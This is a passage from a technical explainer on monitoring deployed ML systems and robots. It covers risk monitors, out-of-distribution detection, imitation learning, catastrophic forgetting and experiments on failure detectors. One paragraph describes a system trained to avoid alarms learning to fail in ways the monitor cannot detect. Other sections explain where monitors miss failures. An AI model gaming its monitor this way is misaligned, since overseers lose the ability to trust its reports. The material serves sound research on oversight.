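The slower approach is more useful because it tests whether the system has become unacceptably bad. It tracks the running risk, which is the average loss since release, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds the risk before release by more than an agreed tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with fewer true answers. A second model guesses the answers for unchecked tasks, and the method uses a few checked tasks to correct the risk estimate based on those guesses. For example, if the guesses imply a 3% error rate, and the true rate on the checked tasks is two percentage points higher than the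 guessed rate on those tasks, the corrected estimate is 5%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the guesses are, but poor guesses make it noisier.

In a test with one checked and 15 unchecked images per step, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' monitor raised its alarm around step 760, and a monitor that used only the checked images raised one around step 800. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms around steps 500 and 530, respectively. Adding unchecked data made detection modestly faster, though Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high.

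An error rate averaged since release also reacts slowly after a long good period. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 10% after 10,000 tasks, the true average takes another 1,250 tasks to rise above 2%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Page's test detects the same jump in about 80 tasks.

### Overlapping data and systems that adapt

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that a system in use can easily violate. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasting models that keep adjusting to their own recent errors while a monitor tracks the same errors. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 true values used to evaluate them. One odd value therefore affects the errors of 96 forecasts in a row, and the betting score counts it as new evidence each time.

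In a simulation where nothing had changed, the monitor raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had its own noise, in line with the 5% limit. When the forecasts shared values, it did so in 58 or 59 of the 60. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a fixed scoring rule. It also reduced false alarms for a model that was still learning, but no proof covers that case. Consecutive camera images from a car overlap in much the same way, so thirty wrong detections in one second may amount to a single error.

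Adaptation can also hide a real change. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the adjusting model adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which the change could no longer be detected from its errors. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. Running a frozen copy alongside the adapting model therefore keeps the change detectable, but requires running two models. An alarm from the copy shows that the world has changed, but not necessarily that the adapted system is doing worse.

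### What stays hidden without ground truth

The cumulative sum test in the robot example requires a record of which tasks ended in an error. Inputs are much easier to collect, but a change in inputs alone does not show whether the error rate has risen or fallen. If the warehouse robot gets 0.5% of boxes and 5.5% of soft bags wrong, and one parcel in ten is a bag, its overall error rate is 1%. That rate doubles if bags rise to three in ten and halves if they disappear. A monitor that only compares old and new inputs may raise an alarm in both cases. Telling them apart requires the error rate for each kind of parcel, measured against ground truth, and the assumption that those rates still hold.

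Under concept shift, a monitor may be unable to detect the change from the data it receives. Suppose the warehouse gives bay 7 a new purpose, but the parcels and their labels look the same as before. The robot keeps taking parcels to bay 7 with full confidence, but this is now wrong. The model's outputs and confidence depend only on its inputs, so everything the monitor receives has the same distribution before and after the change. Any alarm rule, however good the algorithm and however much data it uses, therefore goes off equally often in both periods. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, so it does no better than a random alarm.

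Methods that work without true answers have to rely on an assumption instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods typically assume the model's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and that this assumption is hard to verify. If people promptly check a small random sample of tasks, they get some true answers without waiting for complaints or visible consequences.

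### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Detecting an out-of-distribution input looks like an easier problem, since the monitor does not need the right answer. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, examines when an algorithm can learn to do this. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version.

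The algorithm trains only on examples from the familiar distribution. In use, a share π of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, and the algorithm is given neither that distribution nor π. Detection is learnable for a given set of possible situations and a given set of candidate detectors if some algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best candidate as the number of training examples grows. The same rate of approach must hold for every situation in the set.

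If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose a robot is trained on cups. In one warehouse, the unfamiliar objects are mugs that look like some of the cups, and they are so common that the best detector flags everything with that look. In another, the unfamiliar objects are shoes, and the best detector accepts everything that looks like those cups. The training data are the same in both warehouses, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two detectors.

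Ruling out overlap does not always make detection learnable. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many for this result to help much in practice. The results are more encouraging for narrower sets of situations, such as a finite number of possible familiar distributions that satisfy a further compatibility condition, or images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

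*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Detection becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some fixed distance apart. A simple detector can then flag any input farther than that distance from every training example. It misses no unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed has a fixed upper limit again.

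These results explain how detectors can do well on benchmarks without any general guarantee. The unfamiliar images in benchmarks often come from collections that look visibly different from the familiar ones. Engineers also still have to choose how to measure the distance between images. For example, two images of the same junction, with and without a police officer's raised hand, are nearly identical pixel by pixel, but a taxi should treat them very differently.

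### Rare failures

Suppose that one task in 10,000 fails, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A million tasks contain 100 failures, of which it flags 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 tasks, or 9,999. Of 10,094 alarms, 0.94% are real. In general, with failure rate r, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of real alarms is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

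At five minutes per alarm, people would spend about 840 hours checking some 10,000 alarms to find the 95 failures. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about as low as the failure rate, which here is one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free tasks with no false alarms.

Staged review, which OpenAI also uses for its agents, passes only the flagged tasks to a slower, more careful check. If this second check confirms 90% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless tasks, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the remaining alarms are then real, and people need about 15 hours to review them. The detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5% because the second check dismisses some real failures. It also never receives the five that the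 monitor missed.

Independence is a strong assumption. A harmless task that the monitor flags is often unusual in some way, so the second check may flag it too, especially if both use the same camera image or underlying model. The 1% rate measured on ordinary tasks is then a poor estimate of the rate on tasks that reach the second check.

| Review of a million tasks | Alarms left | Real alarms | Share real |
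|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 186 | 86 | 46% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 20% | 2,085 | 86 | 4% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 50% | 5,085 | 86 | 1.7% |

Engineers can find out which row applies by testing the second check on the monitor's false alarms instead of on a random sample of tasks.

If missed failures matter more than false alarms, two monitors can run side by side, and an alarm from either one is enough to trigger a response. Two monitors that each miss 5% of failures would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent, but they would raise almost twice as many false alarms as one monitor. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second monitor does not improve the detection rate.

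## Correcting a system by further learning: what theory says

After an alarm or a complaint exposes an error, developers can add examples of the right behaviour to the training data and retrain the model. The new examples help most if they cover the situations the system gets into, which an expert would rarely get into.

### Why imitation drifts

A policy is the rule, here a trained model, that turns what a system observes into an action. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning. People record an expert doing the task, and training adjusts the model until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. This captures skills that are hard to write down. Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, but warn that a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success once the model is in control.

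A policy's actions determine what it observes next. An expert driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few images from the edge. If a model trained on these recordings steers slightly wrong, it reaches the edge, where it has few examples to go by, and its next error is likely to be larger. The system causes this distribution shift itself, even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

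Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then the total cost J satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

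The learner departs from the expert at some point in the run with probability at most Tε, and after that it can lose at most T, so its expected loss is at most T²ε. For some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the run's length, so no general bound in terms of ε and T can be better by more than a constant factor.

With a 1% error per step and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible cost, so it gives no guarantee. The table compares this bound with the costs of two invented systems. One never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost at every step from then on, while the other incurs a cost only at the step in which it makes the mistake.

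| Steps | Bound T²ε | Never recovers | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

Doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the expected number of mistakes for the system that never recovers. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction builds on the one before, so a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, his formula gives about 29 mistakes.

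### Labels for the situations the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let this policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

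After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies, up to a constant,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error on situations that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two disagree. With a 1% error over 100 steps, the total cost rises by at most 1 if a wrong action adds no more than one step, and by at most 5 if recovery takes five steps.

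The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the cost is quadratic again.
- Some policy that the model can represent must do well on all the collected situations together, or ε will not be small.
- The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, with enough runs in each.
- The proof requires a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Deep neural networks generally don't have one.

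The guarantee also covers the best policy in the sequence, which need not be the last, so developers have to compare them.

Two video games in the same paper illustrate the mechanism. In a kart race on a track without barriers, training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never included the position where the learner got stuck.

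DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes is often not feasible. It also needs the learner to reach bad situations, which a car should not do on a public road. Ross and colleagues let the expert make some decisions in early rounds, which reduces but does not eliminate this exposure. A system in operation still supplies some of these situations when a remote operator takes over or a reviewer corrects its trace.

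### When plain imitation is good enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain imitation is better than its reputation. They assume a deterministic expert whose policy the model can represent exactly, one set of weights for all steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these conditions, they bound the chance that a run departs from the expert at any step. The bound shrinks as the number of demonstrated runs grows, and it does not depend on their length. If that chance is 1% for a whole run of 100 steps, the expected extra cost is at most 1. The quadratic bound still holds for a given error per step, but good training makes that error smaller as runs get longer. They also prove that querying the expert interactively cannot improve on their bound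 without further assumptions.

Their conditions often fail, for example when a small network that has to run on board a robot learns from a much larger one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a different benefit of interaction in this case. A learner that can query the expert in the situations it reaches needs to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each possible action, and not the expert's whole policy. They prove that representing the value function alone is not enough in general for methods that learn only from recordings. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the guarantee can require many expert queries, because the number it allows for grows with the fifth power of the task length.

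Continuous actions are a harder case. Results that count exact agreement, such as a coding agent choosing the same word as the expert, don't apply to a robot, which never matches the expert's steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. A deviation that grew by 10% per step, for example, would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Recordings of the expert can fit two different versions of the physics, and a correction that steadies the system under one version destabilises it under the other. On a system the researchers built to be hard, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

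This exponential growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues did not see it when they trained a simulated walker with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it, such as using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. If disturbances can grow on their own, as in a robot that balances, no method that relies only on recordings avoids the exponential growth in general. Labels from the situations a system actually reaches are therefore more useful for such a robot than for a coding agent.

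### Catastrophic forgetting

DAgger trains each new policy on all the data so far. Developers of a large model may want to avoid that expense and train the existing model only on the corrections, but then they risk catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that learned sums. They first taught it the 17 sums that add 1 and a number from 1 to 9, in either order, and then trained it only on sums with a 2. After a single round of these, it no longer answered the first set correctly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got worse at first. French (1999) points out in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that people forget more gradually, citing a study in which volunteers learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one.

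The network stores all its sums in the same weights. Training changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on the current examples, and if the old sums are not among them, nothing counteracts a change that spoils the old answers. A lookup table would not have this problem, since each entry is separate, but it could not answer a sum it had not stored. Researchers describe this problem as a tension between stability, which keeps old skills, and plasticity, which lets the model learn new ones. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but cannot be corrected by training. Plasticity can also decline over many updates, an effect experimenters have measured separately.

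### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, try to protect only the weights that matter for the old task. They derive their method, elastic weight consolidation, from Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for all the weights, A for the old data and B for the new. If A and B are independent given the weights, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

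The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on the new data with its sign reversed, −L_B(θ). The second contains everything that the old data imply about the weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it near θ*, the weights after training on A. Because θ* is close to a peak of this probability, the slope there is about zero and the curvature is the first thing that matters. If they also ignore interactions between weights, they get

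log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the curvature for weight i. The method estimates it with the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs, which needs only first derivatives. Substituting this into Bayes' rule and reversing the signs gives the loss to minimise:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to the old task. The derivation gives λ = 1, but in practice developers choose λ to set how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for a set of Atari games.

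Suppose a model has two weights, that changing them by a and b raises the loss on the old task by ½(100a² + b²), and that the new task requires a + b = 1. Ordinary training changes both weights by 0.5, which raises the old loss by 12.6. A penalty that treats both weights alike gives the same split. Elastic weight consolidation puts almost the whole change on the second weight, with a at about 0.01 and b at 0.99, and the old loss rises by 0.5.

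The method needs no old data after the first training, but it must store the old value and the importance of every weight, which triples the storage for the weights. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replicated the method on images of handwritten digits and found that it also makes the new task somewhat harder to learn. A more serious weakness is that its approximation ignores pairs of weights that may each be safe to change alone but harmful to change together. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues disturbed only weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information, the game scores still fell. They concluded that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

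### Replay and limits on change

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. If an update spoils an old answer, the training loss rises, so training counteracts the update. Replay requires storage for the old examples and computing time to train on examples that the model already handles. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider it impractical when there are many tasks, because the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

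Storing a sample takes less space but protects common situations better than rare ones. If a situation makes up one in 10,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Stored answers can also be out of date. If the warehouse has given bay 7 a new purpose, replaying last year's deliveries teaches the robot the old purpose again.

Developers can also directly limit how far the new model's behaviour moves from the old model's. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' action probabilities, averaged over many inputs. Measuring this during training requires running the old model alongside the new one, which takes extra memory and computation.

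Suppose the old model gives the right action a probability of 1% in some situation and the repair raises it to 99%. The divergence in that situation is about 4.5. If the situation occurs in one input in 20, the repair adds 0.225 to the average divergence, and a cap of 0.02 would rule it out. If it occurs in only one input in 10,000, the repair adds 0.00045 and fits under the cap. But the same cap would also allow the reverse change, from right to wrong, in more than 40 other equally rare situations.

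### Regressions behind a better average

The average test score has the same weakness. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 test cases from 90% to 92%.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 870 | 30 |
| Wrong before the update | 50 | 50 |

The update has repaired 50 cases, or 5%, and broken 30, or 3%. The two averages alone don't show this, because they would be the same if the update had repaired 20 cases and broken none, or repaired all 100 and broken 80. Developers can tell these possibilities apart only by comparing the results case by case. They then still have to look at what broke, because 50 repairs may justify misplacing 30 parcels but not missing 30 pedestrians.

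Some cases may change by chance, because many agents answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Running the old version twice shows how many cases change without any update. If 25 of 1,000 normally go from right to wrong between two such runs, 30 doing so after the update is weak evidence of a regression.

The test set also has to cover the skills the system already had. If it consists mainly of the errors developers set out to repair, scores can rise sharply while the system gets worse at everything else.

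### Errors the monitor never caught

Alarms are a convenient source of corrections, but they only point to errors that the monitor can detect. Suppose a fleet drops 500 parcels a month and delivers another 500 to the wrong bay. The monitor detects 80% of the drops and 10% of the wrong deliveries, so the developers collect 400 examples of drops and 50 of wrong deliveries. Assume that the update prevents 90% of the drops and has no effect on the wrong deliveries.

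| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped parcels | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong deliveries | 500 | 500 |
| All failures | 1,000 | 550 |
| Failures with an alarm | 450 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 16% |

Real alarms have fallen by 80%, but failures have fallen by only 45%. The monitor's detection rate has dropped to about a third of its old value, although nobody has changed the monitor. After more rounds of the same procedure, most of the remaining failures would be wrong deliveries, few of which raise an alarm. If people checked a random sample of tasks without an alarm, the developers could estimate what the monitor misses and get examples to train on. The developers also have to confirm each alarm before training on it, because a robot trained on false alarms learns to avoid harmless actions.

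When training rewards a system for not triggering the monitor's alarm, the system can earn the reward by failing less often or by failing in ways the monitor does not detect. Suppose the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 20%. Undetected failures then rise from 10 to 40 per 10,000 tasks, even though alarms fall from 90 to 10. But if the monitor detects nearly all failures and hidden ones are hard to produce, the easiest way to avoid alarms is to do the task properly. Developers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether failures have become rarer or harder to detect, so a low alarm rate is weaker evidence of reliability after such training than before it.

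Developers need a separate check that has played no part in the training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, recommends keeping tests of real outcomes outside the update loop. In its scheme, developers may use some tests to choose between updates, but they then evaluate the finished candidate on other cases in a concealed audit and use none of the results to train it. The audit loses its independence if developers keep revising the system until it passes.

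### How many clean encounters show that a repair worked

Suppose the repaired system meets the old problem n times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

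p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 encounters without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

Showing that a repair has had some effect takes far less evidence. If the taxi used to mishandle half of all rolling road blocks, it would have had only a 3% chance of handling five in a row correctly without a repair. But five successes would still be consistent with a new failure rate of up to 45%.

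The encounters have to be with the situation in question, because a million ordinary rides contain almost no evidence about rolling road blocks. A fleet that met 200 stopped school buses a day could collect 30,000 encounters in 150 school days. For a situation that the fleet meets only once every two weeks, collecting that many would take over 1,100 years. Developers can stage such situations on a test track or simulate them by the thousand, but then the bound applies to the track or the simulator, and the developers need separate evidence that the real road is similar enough.

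A hundred passes at the same stop in the same light count as fewer than a hundred independent encounters. The monitor also has to detect every failure, since missing half of them would make the record look better than it is. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever an update changes the weights, so a fleet that receives a new model every month would need a thousand encounters a day without a failure to reach 30,000 before the next update.

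## Experiments on failure detectors for robots and vehicles

If a monitor misses failures, then detecting none after a repair is little evidence that the repair worked, so researchers test how many failures the monitor catches. They let a robot attempt a task many times, note which runs fail and compare the outcomes with the alarms. Most monitors in these experiments are learned. At each time step, they use data to compute a score that should be higher when the robot is failing, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

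### What a learned monitor reads

Some monitors use only the input, measuring how far a camera image lies from the training images, usually after a network has reduced each image to a list of numbers called features. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a method that sorts the training features into 64 clusters and scores new inputs by the distance from their features to the nearest cluster centre. The survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reports that input monitors work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. They also miss errors on familiar-looking images, because they have no information about how the system interpreted them.

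Other monitors read internal activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. In one early method that Schotschneider and colleagues describe, the monitor records the range of each activation during training and flags any input that pushes an activation outside that range. Activations reflect both the image and how the network interprets it. But the network can misinterpret an image while every activation stays in its normal range. The monitor also needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not give.

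A monitor can also compare several outputs for the same input, either from different models or as random samples from one model. If a robot is unsure where the cup is, ten sampled movements may end in ten different places. If it has mistaken a bowl for the cup, all ten may head for the bowl, and the monitor has no disagreement to detect. Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. Sampling also takes time. *SAFE* (2025) tested π₀, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ about 1.5 times slower.

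Many robots plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so a monitor can check whether successive plans agree. In *FailureSpot* (2026), π₀ plans 50 steps and carries out five, which leaves 45 steps of the old plan to compare with the new one. A large difference suggests that the robot has lost track of the task. However, a robot that has frozen or is putting a cup in the wrong place can still produce consistent plans. A monitor can also compare different outputs that describe the same scene. The edges in a camera image should coincide with those in the depth map and the object map that a network derives from it, and a mismatch can reveal tampering. If the image itself is misleading, all three may be wrong in the same way.

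The last kind of monitor uses a vision-language model, a general model that can answer questions about images. The model receives recent camera images, the robot's instruction and a prompt to judge whether the robot is making progress. This can detect a robot that is smoothly doing the wrong thing, but each answer takes time, so a cup may fall before the next query. Sentinel, which Christopher Agia and colleagues published in 2024, combined a vision-language model with a plan-consistency score called STAC. When Xu and colleagues compared STAC with newer monitors, they left out the vision-language model to stay as close to real time as possible. STAC alone still needed 1.45 seconds per time step because it samples 256 plans at each step.

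### Setting the threshold

Many of these experiments set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past scores. Suppose engineers have recorded 200 successful runs and want a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each run, sort the 200 scores and set the threshold at the 191st smallest, since (200 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191.

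If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only in the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/201, or just under 5%. This bound holds for any score and any distribution of its values.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 200 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For a given set, the true rate will usually be between about 2.5% and 8%. With fewer than 19 runs, even the highest recorded score is too low to guarantee 5%.

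The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, since the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that scored each run at random would meet the 5% target and detect 5% of the failures. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which fails if the new run involves a different task, a moved camera or a worn gripper.

A single threshold for the whole run has a practical weakness. Scores often rise at the same difficult moment in every run, such as when the gripper closes, and the threshold has to lie above that peak. A smaller but abnormal rise at a quiet moment then goes unnoticed. Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold vary with time:

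threshold(t) = μ(t) + h · s(t)

Engineers calculate the average score μ(t) at each step, and a scale s(t) for its normal variation, from one group of successful runs. In a second group, they find each run's largest rise above the average, measured in units of s(t), and choose h so that about 95% of these runs stay below the threshold. The 5% limit still applies to the whole run.

Xu and colleagues tested STAC with a constant threshold and a varying one. When a simulated robot had to put a square nut on a rod, successful runs took 151 steps on average. STAC raised alarms at step 352 on average with the constant threshold and at step 119 with the varying one. In a task with a drinks can and a moved camera, the varying threshold also led to earlier alarms, but a weighted measure of accuracy fell from 26% to 5%.

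### Learning from successful runs only

A robot can fail in so many ways that collecting examples of each is impractical. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to put a nut on a rod, and it sometimes let the nut slip early or late, placed it at several wrong angles, or never picked it up. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs and treats anything that differs enough from them as a failure.

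The experiments compared nine scores. The most reliable, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The network tends to turn unfamiliar observations into numbers too large for typical noise, so the score is the sum of their squares. Computing this score takes about 0.04 seconds per step. Another score, RND, uses a network trained to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is good on familiar data and poor elsewhere, so the score is the size of the mismatch between the two networks' outputs.

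The simulated tests covered four tasks, with 1,000 runs of each under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through. Smaller series used a second type of robot policy. A real robot with two arms had to either fold a towel or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill, with 20 or 50 test runs per setting. All thresholds were set for a target of 5% false alarms.

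FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. A balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a detection rate of 57% if the false alarm rate were exactly at its 5% target, or 76% if the false alarm rate were 24%. Both figures are averages that use whichever score did best in each setting, which a user could not know in advance. The logpZO score was among the best three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, RND in 10 and STAC in 9.

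On average, the alarms came before a successful run would have finished. This doesn't show how far ahead of a failure they came, because a run may have gone wrong long before that point. In several examples from Xu and colleagues, the score jumps just as the nut slips from the gripper or the robot arms drop a hammer. Such an alarm comes too late to prevent the drop, though the robot may still have time to pick up the nut and try again.

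The robot results are based on few cases. In the undisturbed towel task, the robot failed in two of 50 runs, and Xu and colleagues put both failures into the test set of 20, so the detection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%. They also used between 12 and 23 successful runs to set the margin h. With 12, a new successful run has up to a one-in-13 chance of exceeding all of them, so the 5% limit is not guaranteed.

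The detectors had the most difficulty when conditions changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that these successful runs were often slow and jerky, and perhaps deserved an alarm. Thresholds set from successful runs under the changed conditions worked better, but in operation such runs are not available when conditions first change.

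### Learning from failures and moving to new tasks

A vision-language-action model can attempt tasks for which nobody has recorded any runs, but it fails more often on them. *SAFE* trains a monitor on successful and failed runs of some tasks, then tests it on others. The monitor uses a small network to compute a failure score from the features in the model's last layer, which adds less than a millisecond per step. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong, and down at every step of a successful one.

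The real-robot test used one arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. For each task the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs. They kept three tasks out of training and repeated the experiment with five different choices of tasks. The table shows how well the scores separated failures from successes. Each number is the percentage of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run scored higher, so chance would give 50.

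| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler network | 87 | 64 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 77 | 59 |
| Distance to stored features | 80 | 60 |
| logpZO | 64 | 52 |
| RND | 62 | 46 |
| Consistency of single plans | 45 | 38 |

On new tasks every score was much weaker, and the two best learned scores from FAIL-Detect were close to chance. SAFE's researchers had retrained those scores on the model's features and on failures as well as successes, so the comparison is not quite a test of FAIL-Detect itself. It still suggests that a score can learn to recognize particular tasks instead of failure. In simulation, SAFE reached 77 or 78 on new tasks and the best other method 74, but this lead is uncertain because results varied by several points or more with the choice of tasks. The researchers suspect that results on the real robot were poorer because the tasks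 were more varied and their failures had less in common.

In the simulated tests, a monitor could easily score well for the wrong reason. In LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A monitor that only measured elapsed time would therefore separate the two perfectly. To avoid this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the time when the shortest run ended.

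The false alarm limit also did not hold reliably on new tasks. The researchers set thresholds on familiar tasks, and on the new ones the false alarm rate stayed near the target in two of five series and exceeded it in the other three.

SAFE often raised its alarm before a person watching the video would have stepped in. In one simulated series, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, with a target false alarm rate of 15%. The robot could hardly have made a mistake by then, so the score was probably picking up starting positions or tasks in which failure was common. Training on whole-run labels encourages this. Such a forecast can be useful for deciding whether to let the robot start, but it doesn't identify an error.

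The human labels were uncertain too. When a robot froze or kept missing an object, the labellers waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure, which makes the monitor's alarms look earlier. If a run seemed fine until time ran out, they marked the failure at the very end.

Later work addresses some of these problems. For *FailureSpot*, researchers reviewed the videos frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing the object, getting stuck or moving aimlessly. They then scored the monitor at every time step, so any alarm before the failure began counted as false. Scoring each run as a whole would instead give a monitor full credit for flagging a failed run from the first second.

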